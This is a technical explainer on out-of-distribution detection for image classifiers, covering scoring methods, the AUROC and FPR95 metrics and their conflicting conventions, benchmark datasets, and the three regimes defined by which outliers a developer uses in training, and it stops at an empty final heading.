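# Unsupervised, semi-supervised and supervised out-of-distribution detection: which outlier data may be used in training

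## What out-of-distribution detection is, and its three regimes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten categories will assign any image to one of them, even an X-ray or a page of text, and often with high confidence. A detector running alongside the classifier lets the system decline to classify such an input and instead pass it to a person or fall back on a more cautious policy. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term to 2017 in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. One of their examples is a driving system that must warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data.

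Detectors differ in which outliers their builders use to develop them. Some builders use none. Others train the detector on a stand-in collection, such as random images from the web, and hope it will also catch other kinds of outliers. Still others train or tune it on samples of the same outliers that will appear in the test. A high test score means something different in each case. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, as do most of the examples below.

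### In-distribution data and outliers

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution that the model's developers want it to handle. Data from any other distribution are OOD data, or outliers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work of how different the other distribution must be, and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of some 40 detection methods. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD relative to the ID distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε above 0, some region of pairs of inputs and correct labels holds more than δ of its probability and less than ε of the ID distribution's. With δ at 0.99, more than 99% of the outliers must fall where the ID distribution puts practically no probability. In their example, a photograph of a car is OOD relative to a dataset of animals because the image and the label "car" never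 occur together in that dataset.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting outlying text, instead defines outliers one input at a time. An input x is OOD if its probability density under the ID distribution, p(x), falls below a cut-off. A rare but legitimate input may fall below the cut-off too. Testers can't compute either definition directly, because the true ID distribution is unknown. In practice, benchmark builders take one public dataset as ID and other public datasets, with different classes, as the outliers.

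Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the set of labels changes, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but look different, for example because of blur or a change of style. Most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, so a blurred photo of a dog still counts as ID for a classifier of dogs. But what counts as OOD depends on the application. In medical imaging, developers may prefer a model that refuses any image that departs from the training conditions, whatever it depicts.

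Several neighbouring fields have nearly the same goal as OOD detection. In anomaly detection, the ID data are called "normal" and treated as a whole, so the detector need not distinguish the classes within them. In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort the known classes and reject unknown ones, which for classification is the same problem as OOD detection. However, Yang and colleagues point out that open-set recognition discourages additional training data by design, because its theoretical guarantees depend on that restriction. Training on stand-in outliers, which is ordinary practice in OOD detection, would therefore probably break the rules of open-set recognition.

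### Scores and thresholds

A detector usually computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x and flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold. Otherwise, it treats x as in-distribution (ID). Some papers reverse the sign of the score, so a high score means ID and the inequality is reversed too.

The standard baseline score needs only an ordinary classifier. The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number z for each class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one by dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The largest probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the OOD score is its negative, S(x) = −MSP. If the classifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.97, the score is −0.97. If its best guess is "frog" at 0.40, the score is −0.40, and this higher score means the input is more outlying. *Deep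 Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) credits this baseline to a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who observed that trained classifiers give anomalous inputs a lower maximum probability, on average, than ID inputs. However, networks also make confident predictions on some anomalous inputs, and most later methods try to correct for that.

The threshold turns a score into a decision, and its effect can be hard to see in benchmark figures. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) combined a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with ODIN, a refinement of MSP that rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters the input. They set the threshold λ so that the detector flagged 5% of the ID images. It then missed 4.3% of the outliers from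 Tiny ImageNet, also a set of small photographs, and 50.9% of those from SVHN, a set of house numbers. Under the same test, a second detector missed 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers and 5.0% of the SVHN outliers. A deployed system has to use one threshold for whatever outliers arrive, so which detector is better depends on the outliers.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 in-distribution inputs and 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs through a classifier and sorts them by maximum softmax probability.

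| Maximum softmax probability | ID inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 550 | 50 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 300 | 50 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 100 | 100 |
| below 0.70 | 50 | 800 |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each threshold, the curve shows the share of outliers the detector catches and the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlying score than a randomly chosen ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and complete separation of the two groups gives 100%.

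The example has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs of one outlier and one ID input. Inputs in the same band are treated as tied, and each tie counts as half a correctly ranked pair, just as *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts equal scores. The 800 outliers in the bottom row are ranked correctly against the 950 ID inputs in the rows above and tie with the 50 in their own row, which gives 800 × (950 + 25) = 780,000. The other rows add 100 × (850 + 50) = 90,000, 50 × (550 + 150) = 35,000 and 50 × 275 = 13,750. The total is 918,750, so the AUROC is about 91.9%.

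AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 is the false positive rate at one demanding threshold, where the detector catches 95% of the positive class. The tester has to decide which class counts as positive.

If outliers are the positive class, the detector must flag every input with an MSP of 0.99 or less to catch 950 of the 1,000 outliers. It then also flags 300 + 100 + 50 = 450 ID inputs, which are false alarms, so the FPR95 is 45%.

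If the ID inputs are instead the positive class, the detector must accept every input with an MSP of 0.70 or more to accept 950 of the 1,000 ID inputs. It then also accepts 50 + 50 + 100 = 200 outliers, so the FPR95, which here is the share of outliers missed, is 20%.

Both calculations use the same classifier, scores and inputs. The AUROC is 91.9% in both, provided that the tester reverses the sign of the score along with the labels, but the FPR95 falls from 45% to 20%.

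AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) also depends on the choice, as well as on the proportion of outliers in the test, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that proportion. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. At the 0.99 threshold, 950 of the 1,400 flagged inputs are outliers, so precision is 68%. If the test had 200 outliers to 1,000 ID inputs, the 1:5 ratio that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the same detector at the same threshold would flag 190 outliers and 450 ID inputs, and precision would fall to 30%.

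### Two measures called FPR95

Both versions of FPR95 are in common use, usually under the same name. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 of 34.9% for the MSP baseline on CIFAR-10 means that the detector raises a false alarm on 34.9% of ID images when it catches 95% of the outliers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), who introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID images as positive, as do Bitterwolf and colleagues. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines FPR95 with ID data as positive, in nearly the same words as the ODIN paper. The convention has also changed between versions of the same benchmark. *OpenOOD* (2022) took ID samples as positive for AUROC and AUPR, whereas Zhang and colleagues made outliers positive in version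 1.5.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* when comparing their ship classifier with earlier methods. They found that papers that cite one another switch between the two calculations without saying so, and they proposed calling the metric FPR95-OOD when outliers are the positive class and FPR95-ID when ID data are. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the same mismatch, as well as papers that never state which class is positive.

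The two figures are different points on the same curve, and a reader cannot calculate one from the other without the full curve. The choice of convention can also change which of two detectors ranks higher. Compared with the detector in the worked example, a second detector could have a better FPR95-OOD (30% against 45%) but a worse FPR95-ID (35% against 20%). FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable. AUROC is safer for comparisons across papers, although it gives less information about any particular threshold.

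The two metrics also differ in whether setting the threshold requires outliers. A developer can set the FPR95-ID threshold from ID data alone, by accepting 95% of held-out ID inputs, which Hofmann and colleagues describe as the usual procedure. The FPR95-OOD threshold depends on the scores of the test outliers, so a developer who has never seen those outliers could not set it before deployment. FPR95-OOD is still adequate for describing how much the two sets of scores overlap.

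### The recurring image datasets

A handful of image datasets appear again and again in this literature. The descriptions below follow Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck | ID data |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 images of the same size in 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10 | ID data, or test outliers for CIFAR-10 |
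| SVHN | 32 × 32 photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes | Test outliers, sometimes ID data |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 classes from ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | ID data or test outliers |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | A very large and varied collection of 32 × 32 images from the web | Stand-in outliers for training |
| ImageNet | Photographs in about 22,000 classes; the usual subset, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images | ID data (ImageNet-1K) or stand-in outliers (the larger collection) |

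Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, and Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so a researcher who uses one of these datasets as ID data and another as outliers has to check for overlap. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet for this reason before using it to test CIFAR classifiers.

ID and outlier classes can be very similar even when they don't overlap. CIFAR-10 has a class "truck" and CIFAR-100 has a class "pickup truck", so a benchmark that uses CIFAR-100 as outliers counts it as an error when a CIFAR-10 model accepts a pickup as a truck. Outliers that closely resemble the ID data are called near-OOD, and clearly different ones are called far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues classed CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, and house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD.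 For ImageNet-1K, they grouped the datasets by how hard the outliers were to detect in practice, because its 1,000 classes cover so much that closeness in meaning is hard to judge.

Near-OOD detection is usually harder than far-OOD detection, as expected. With MSP as the detector, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD and 85.2% on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, and 88.0% and 90.7% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 80.3% on near-OOD and 77.8% on far-OOD data. "Near" and "far" describe the content of the images, so detection with a given classifier can still be easier on the near group.

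### Three regimes

Out-of-distribution detection has three regimes, which differ in how the outliers a developer uses before testing relate to the test outliers. The test outliers are those used to score the final detector.

In the unsupervised regime, the developer uses no real outliers in training or tuning. In the semi-supervised regime, the developer uses auxiliary outliers as stand-ins for the test outliers, choosing them without sampling the test outliers and keeping the two sets separate. In the supervised regime, the developer uses labelled samples from the test outlier distribution.

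Suppose a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier will be tested on SVHN images of house numbers. An unsupervised detector trains only on CIFAR-10 images. A semi-supervised detector might also train on images from 80 Million Tiny Images. A supervised detector trains on SVHN images labeled as outliers and is tested on other SVHN images.

| What the developer may use before the test | Unsupervised | Semi-supervised | Supervised |
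|---|---|---|---|
| ID training data | yes | yes | yes |
| Auxiliary outliers, for training | no | yes | yes |
| Validation outliers separate from the test outliers, for choosing settings | no | yes | yes |
| Labelled samples from the test outlier distribution | no | no | yes |
| The individual test inputs | no | no | no |

The last row holds in every regime. A supervised detector is still tested on new images, but they are of the same kind as the outliers it trained on, so a good result shows that it can recognise more outliers of that kind. A semi-supervised detector must apply what it learned from one kind of outlier to another, and an unsupervised detector must work from the ID data alone.

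The best-known semi-supervised method is Outlier Exposure (OE), in which Hendrycks and colleagues train a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when given an auxiliary outlier. They chose this regime because developers rarely know in advance what outliers will appear. They said their results were not directly comparable with those of Liang and colleagues, who tuned their detector's parameters for each source of test outliers.

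At a minimum, auxiliary and test outliers must have no images in common. Hendrycks and colleagues went further and also kept the datasets distinct. They trained their CIFAR classifiers with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing every image that also occurs in the CIFAR sets, and their Tiny ImageNet classifiers with outliers from the larger ImageNet collection, excluding ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues require that no class among the training outliers recur among the test outliers. They adopted this rule after finding that the first version of their benchmark had broken it, which in their judgement had silently turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. If a detector trains on photographs of bottles from one dataset and is tested on bottles from another, it is not being tested on a new kind of outlier, even if no photograph occurs twice. Separate classes are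 therefore the better criterion, though separation is still a matter of degree, since two classes with different names can look much alike.

Some cases are harder to classify. A detector trained with artificial outliers generated from the ID data is still unsupervised, because it uses no real outliers. Becktor and colleagues, for example, generate them by sampling unlikely points around each class in the network's internal representation. A detector trained on ID data alone is semi-supervised if the developer uses outliers to choose a setting, such as how much ODIN alters its input, and those outliers are separate from the test outliers. It still learns far less from outliers than a detector trained on them. Zhang and colleagues classify such detectors differently. They tune on validation outliers wherever a method has settings to tune, but list these methods separately from those that train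 "with outlier data". If the developer tunes on the test outliers themselves, the detector is supervised, whatever its training data. Detectors that use unlabelled mixtures of ID data and test outliers, such as a system collects in use, don't fit neatly into any of the three regimes.

The regime depends on the whole experiment, not just the algorithm. For example, running the OE procedure on samples of the test outliers produces a supervised detector.

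### Class labels are a separate question

In machine learning, "supervised" also has the older and more general meaning that the training data have labels. For a detector, these are usually the class labels of the ID data, such as "cat" or "truck" for an image. Whether a developer has these labels doesn't depend on whether they have outliers.

MSP needs class labels to train its classifier, but it needs no outliers. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, tested how well a detector could work without class labels. Their method uses no outliers either. It first trains a network by contrastive learning, which teaches the network to give two altered copies of one image similar internal representations and different images dissimilar ones. It then groups the representations of the ID images into clusters and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest cluster, adjusted for how widely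 that cluster spreads in each direction.

The same paper then adds each kind of information separately. One extension uses class labels, when they are available, to treat all images of a class as similar during contrastive training. Another gives the detector one to five samples from each class of the target outlier dataset and scores an input by whether it lies closer to the ID data or to those samples. This second extension is supervised in the sense used above, but it still needs no ID class labels.

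| Regime | Without ID class labels | With ID class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | SSD in its basic form | MSP |
| Semi-supervised | A two-way classifier of ID data against auxiliary outliers | MSP after Outlier Exposure |
| Supervised | SSD with a few samples of the target outliers | ODIN with settings tuned on the test outliers |

Class labels affect performance, so they can distort a comparison meant to test the effect of outlier data. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, note that anomaly-detection methods, which ignore class labels, typically do worse on OOD benchmarks than methods that use them. If a detector trained with both auxiliary outliers and class labels beats one trained with neither, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the outliers. In a fair test of auxiliary outliers, either both detectors use class labels or neither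 does.

### Unsettled names

Researchers do not agree on what to call out-of-distribution detection or its three regimes. This can cause confusion because the same word can refer to the outliers, the class labels or the training algorithm.

Liznerski and colleagues name methods by algorithm. Their "unsupervised OE" starts from a one-class method, which learns a compact region around the normal data, and adds auxiliary outliers that the network must keep outside that region. Their "supervised OE" trains a standard classifier to tell normal data from the same auxiliary outliers. The two methods differ in the shape of the region they accept as normal. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the network's representation and accepts everything on one side, including points far from any normal example, whereas the one-class method accepts only points near a centre. This distinction is useful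 when the auxiliary outliers are few or lopsided, but it does not describe how those outliers relate to the test data. Liznerski and colleagues mention that other authors call their "unsupervised OE" semi-supervised.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the supervised setting as one where the practitioner has some OOD data of interest. They say that data fully indicative of the outliers met in use are hard to find, so a large and varied auxiliary collection serves as a stand-in. They call training on this collection "supervised" too, so the term covers both real samples of the outliers of interest and substitutes for them. They call their own method "semi-supervised" because it can work with no outliers, a few, or many.

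Sehwag and colleagues, by contrast, use "supervised" to refer to ID class labels. By their definition, MSP is a supervised detector even though it uses no outliers in training. Outlier Exposure on a multi-class classifier is also supervised because the classifier learns from class labels, regardless of the auxiliary outliers.

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019) points out that "semi-supervised" has two meanings in anomaly detection. Most methods under that name use labelled normal data and no labelled anomalies, while a few use labelled anomalies too. The paper uses the term only for the broader setting, in which a large unlabelled set comes with a small number of labelled normal and anomalous examples. A detector trained on normal data alone is called "semi-supervised" in much of the older literature and "unsupervised" in most work on OOD detection.

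| Authors and term | What the term covers | Regime as defined above |
|---|---|---|
| Liznerski and colleagues, "unsupervised OE" | One-class method with auxiliary outliers | Semi-supervised |
| Liznerski and colleagues, "supervised OE" | Standard classifier of normal data against auxiliary outliers | Semi-supervised |
| Hofmann and colleagues, "supervised" | Training on auxiliary outliers | Semi-supervised |
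| Sehwag and colleagues, "supervised" | Training with ID class labels | Any of the three |
| Older anomaly detection, "semi-supervised" | Training on labelled normal data only | Unsupervised |
| Ruff and colleagues, "semi-supervised" | Unlabelled data with some labelled normal examples and anomalies | Semi-supervised or supervised, depending on the test anomalies |

From here on, "unsupervised", "semi-supervised" and "supervised" refer only to how the outliers used before testing relate to the test outliers. Where class labels matter, we write "with class labels" or "without class labels". We define the terms this way because the relation to the test outliers determines what we can conclude from a test score. If a detector has trained on house numbers as outliers, its success on house numbers is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of image. This holds whether the detector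 was trained with a one-class method or as a standard classifier, and with or without class labels.

The term "semi-supervised" can be confusing here. In the rest of machine learning, it describes a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples, but auxiliary outliers are in effect all labelled, since the developer presents every one of them as an outlier. The supervision is partial because these outliers come from a different source than the outliers in the test.

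## Detecting outliers without having seen any

An unsupervised detector has only ID data to work from, so its designer must decide in advance what makes an input unusual. The designer can look for signs of unfamiliarity in an existing classifier, such as low confidence, estimate how probable each input is, train a network specifically to recognise ID data, or generate artificial outliers. Each option involves a guess about where outliers lie, and the detector does badly when the guess is wrong.

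### Scores from a trained classifier

MSP ignores part of what a classifier computes. The softmax depends only on the differences between the class outputs z, usually called logits. A three-class classifier with logits of 10, 2 and 2 therefore has the same maximum probability, 0.999, as one with logits of 5, −3 and −3. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits, which they call the energy:

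E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is about −10 for the first set of logits and −5 for the second, and a higher energy means a more outlying input. The identity log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxₖ zₖ links the two scores. ID inputs tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so these terms partly cancel in MSP. In one example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

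Liu and colleagues compared energy with MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using six sets of test outliers. Energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, with ID images as the positive class. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and SVHN. Later results are also mixed. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 energy had a slightly lower AUROC than MSP for near-OOD images (86.9% against 87.7%) and a slightly higher one for far-OOD images (91.7% against 91.0%).

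The training loss alone doesn't determine the energy of any input. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not those probabilities. This weakens the theoretical case for the energy score, in which Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID inputs. If ID inputs do end up with low energy, that is an empirical fact about trained networks.

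Distance-based scores use the classifier's features instead, usually the vector h(x) of activations just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis distance treats the ID features as a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix C:

S(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

When class labels are available, a detector can compute this distance to the mean of each class and keep the smallest. The matrix C⁻¹ corrects for how widely the ID features spread in each direction. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. An input 10 units from the mean in the first direction scores (10/10)² = 1, while an input 5 units away in the second scores (5/1)² = 25. Ordinary distance would rank them in the opposite order. Sehwag and colleagues examined these directions one at a time, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and found that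 the directions with the most spread were the least useful for telling the two datasets apart.

A nearest-neighbour detector drops the Gaussian assumption. It stores the training features and scores a new input x by the distance from h(x) to its k-th closest stored neighbour. On the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.7% for nearest neighbours and 86.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite order on the inputs to a text-summarisation model, where the Mahalanobis distance averaged 88.4% and nearest neighbours 80.4%.

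### Density models

If an outlier is an input with low probability density under the ID distribution, the obvious approach is to estimate that density. PixelCNN++, a neural network, does this for images by estimating the probability of each pixel given the pixels before it, then multiplying these probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. The OOD score is the image's negative log-probability divided by the number of pixels, so improbable images get high scores.

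Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and tested it on several kinds of outliers.

| Test outliers | AUROC of PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% |
| Noise with only two possible values (Rademacher) | 44.2% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 76.4% |
| Textures | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% |
| SVHN | 15.8% |

An AUROC of 15.8% is far worse than guessing. If we draw one SVHN image and one CIFAR-10 image at random, the model assigns a higher probability to the SVHN house number about 84% of the time, even though it was trained only on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2% but lower it on Gaussian noise to zero. A developer would also have to see SVHN images first to know that the score should be reversed.

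*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that ranking inputs by their density under the ID distribution is equivalent to ranking them with the best possible classifier of ID data against uniform noise. This helps to explain why density is a poor guide for detecting outliers.

The proof takes two lines. Scale the pixels to lie between 0 and 1, so that uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere. Let π be the share of inputs that are ID, let the rest be noise, and write λ for (1 − π)/π. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is ID is

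P(ID | x) = π p(x) / (π p(x) + (1 − π) · 1) = p(x) / (p(x) + λ)

The derivative of t/(t + λ) with respect to t is λ/(t + λ)², which is always positive, so P(ID | x) increases whenever p(x) does.

The two scores therefore rank all inputs in the same order for any λ. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that order, so both scores get identical results on every set of test outliers.

A method trained without outliers can still assume an outlier distribution. Density scoring assumes that outliers are distributed as uniform noise, which in images looks like television static. A detector can learn to tell photographs of animals and vehicles from static without learning anything that separates those photographs from ones of house numbers.

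More generally, if the outliers have density q(x), the best possible ranking is by p(x)/q(x), and density scoring is the special case where q is constant. Some detectors use a different q. Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss one that trains a second density model on perturbed ID images and scores inputs by the ratio of the two densities. Its designers still choose q through their choice of perturbation.

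The equivalence holds for exact densities and ideal classifiers, so it can't fully account for the SVHN result. PixelCNN++ may also have estimated p(x) badly. But the equivalence does mean that a better density estimate would not necessarily solve the problem, because even the exact density is only guaranteed to be the best score against uniform noise. In experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that density models and the corresponding two-way classifiers did similarly poorly compared with methods that use class labels.

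### One-class and self-supervised training

A developer can train a network to map ID inputs into a small region and flag inputs that land outside it, without estimating a density. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description) does this with a hypersphere. In its simplest form, the developer fixes a centre c and trains a network φ to minimise the average of ‖φ(x) − c‖² over the ID data. The OOD score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, S(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network could reduce the training average to zero by mapping every input to c, which would make the score useless, so the design has to prevent this, for example by removing the constant terms from the network's layers. Later versions also train on outliers, which the network learns to map away from the centre.

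Self-supervised training gives the network a task that it can learn from unlabelled data. In SSD, the contrastive method of Sehwag and colleagues, the network represents each of the two altered copies of every image in a training batch as a vector u of length one. For copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ) ]

The sum covers every other copy in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. After training, SSD scores each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of ID features. A single cluster worked best with features from the end of the network.

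Sehwag and colleagues compared these approaches using CIFAR-10 without class labels as the ID data. They included an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an image and uses the reconstruction error as the score, and a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated.

| Method | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.5% | 51.3% |
| PixelCNN++ | 15.8% | 52.4% |
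| Deep SVDD | 14.5% | 52.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 97.9% | 81.2% |
| SSD | 99.6% | 90.6% |

The first three methods have quite different objectives, but all of them rank house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 images and perform close to chance on CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that none of them requires the network to represent what an image shows. Deep SVDD even rewards the network for discarding differences between images, which contrastive learning trains it to keep.

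Another SSD experiment supports the idea that better features make better detectors. Raising τ from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the accuracy of a classifier built on SSD's features from 70.8% to 90.5% and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 66.7% to 89.5%.

SSD can also do better than a network trained with class labels, but this depends on the datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, SSD reached 69.6%, which is still weak, against 55.3% for a network trained with labels and scored in the same way. With ImageNet as ID data and ImageNet-O as outliers, SSD fell to 45.2%, below chance, while the network trained with labels reached 75.5%.

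### Synthetic outliers

Every unsupervised method assumes something about outliers, so a developer may prefer to make the assumption explicit by generating artificial outliers and training on them. The simplest way is to add noise to in-distribution images. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

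A more elaborate approach uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). A generator G turns random numbers into images, while a discriminator D tries to tell these images from real ones. In a 2018 design by Lee and colleagues, the generator must also produce images that leave the classifier unsure. Zheng, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, write the combined objective as

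min over G, max over D: E_G[ℓ(x)] + E_ID[log D(x)] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E_G is the average over generated images, E_ID is the average over ID images, and ℓ(x) measures how far the classifier's prediction is from equal probability for every class. The first term pushes the generator towards images that the classifier can't confidently assign to a class, while the other two push it towards realistic ones. The generator should then produce images at the edge of the ID distribution, and the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on them.

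Hendrycks and colleagues tested this design in 2018. Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network on samples from each set of test outliers, which would make the detector supervised, so Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all of them. On CIFAR-10, GAN images raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, but they also raised the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real auxiliary images then raised the AUROC to 97.2% and cut the false alarm rate to 11.8%. These last figures reflect both kinds of outliers, but the real images clearly helped far more than the GAN images had.

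Zheng and colleagues identified one reason why generated images can work poorly as artificial outliers. A generator trained only on ID data tends to produce ID content, so some of the supposed outliers may clearly show an ID class, such as a horse, and training on them lowers the classifier's confidence on horses. In their tests, detection got worse as the share of such images grew. Their method, published in 2023, divides the generator's random inputs into two regions. Images from one region serve as artificial ID data and images from the other as artificial outliers. The network learns to tell these two groups apart while representing the artificial ID data like the real ID data. A horse among the artificial outliers then does less harm, because the network no longer has to separate it directly from real horses.

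Other methods avoid generating images at all. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, designed mainly for object detection, makes outliers in the network's feature space, which has far fewer dimensions than an image. It repeats four steps throughout training:

1. Compute the mean feature vector of each class from recent ID examples, along with one covariance matrix for all classes.
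2. Draw random points from the resulting Gaussian around each class and keep only those whose density falls below a small value ε, so that they lie at the edge of the class.
3. Pass these points through the last layer of the network and compute their energy.
4. Adjust the network so that the virtual outliers have high energy and the ID examples low energy, while it continues to learn its normal task.

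For the fourth step, VOS adds a loss to the usual training objective. With v for a virtual outlier, σ for the logistic function and g for a small network that rescales the energy, the loss is

L = −E_v[log σ(g(E(v)))] − E_ID[log(1 − σ(g(E(x))))]

This is the standard loss for a two-way classifier, with the energy as its only input.

Du and colleagues trained object detectors on two datasets and tested them on MS-COCO objects that belonged to none of the known classes. On both datasets, VOS had a lower FPR95, with ID objects as the positive class, than GAN images or the plain energy score, which needs no synthetic outliers. With PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, as ID data, the FPR95 was 47.5% for VOS, 60.9% for GAN images and 56.9% for the energy score, so here the GAN was worse than no synthesis. With driving scenes as ID data, it was 44.3% for VOS, 57.0% for GAN images and 60.1%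 for the energy score.

Its advantage does not extend to the standard image-classification benchmark. Wang and colleagues report the figures below for CIFAR-10 with near-OOD test images. NPOS is a later synthesis method that does not assume Gaussian classes.

| Method | Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | Real auxiliary images | 94.1% |
| BootOOD | Mixtures of ID features | 92.4% |
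| Nearest neighbours | None | 90.7% |
| MSP | None | 87.7% |
| NPOS | Synthetic features | 87.3% |
| VOS | Synthetic features | 86.7% |

VOS and NPOS did slightly worse than MSP, the baseline that both set out to improve on. BootOOD, the method of Wang and colleagues, did much better, and it relies on a regularity called neural collapse. When training continues well past the point where a classifier makes no errors on its training data, the features of each class shrink towards the class mean, and the class means settle at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another. BootOOD then takes features hᵢ and hⱼ from two different classes and mixes them:

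h = a hᵢ + (1 − a) hⱼ, with a drawn at random between 0 and 1

Under neural collapse, such mixtures lie closer to the centre than real ID features do. If there are K classes with means at distance m from the centre, a mixture of two class means lies at a squared distance of

m² [1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 + 1/(K − 1))]

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and an equal mixture, this is m² × 4/9, so the mixture lies at two thirds of the usual distance. During training, BootOOD pushes its mixtures towards even spacing at several smaller distances, which teaches the network to give short feature vectors to anything that falls between classes. At test time, a short vector suggests an outlier.

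With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, BootOOD beat every other method in the comparison on near-OOD images, including methods trained on real auxiliary outliers. The 2018 finding that synthetic outliers help less than real ones therefore no longer holds in general, although real outliers still give the best results on CIFAR-10.

These results depend heavily on the final score. On CIFAR-10, BootOOD uses the length of the feature vector and reaches an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 89.2% when it uses MSP. On CIFAR-100, feature length gives only 43.1%, and Wang and colleagues use the entropy of the class probabilities instead. They say they chose the score for each dataset using only ID validation images. Outlier detection can't be measured without outliers, so they must have used some indirect criterion, which a developer with a new dataset would need to know.

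Synthetic outliers also depend on their designer's assumptions about where real ones will be. VOS places synthetic outliers at the edge of each class and BootOOD places them between classes. Both placements suit real outliers that resemble the ID data. Wang and colleagues also made outliers by shuffling parts of the features, which tended to help more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones.

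### When synthetic outliers count as real ones

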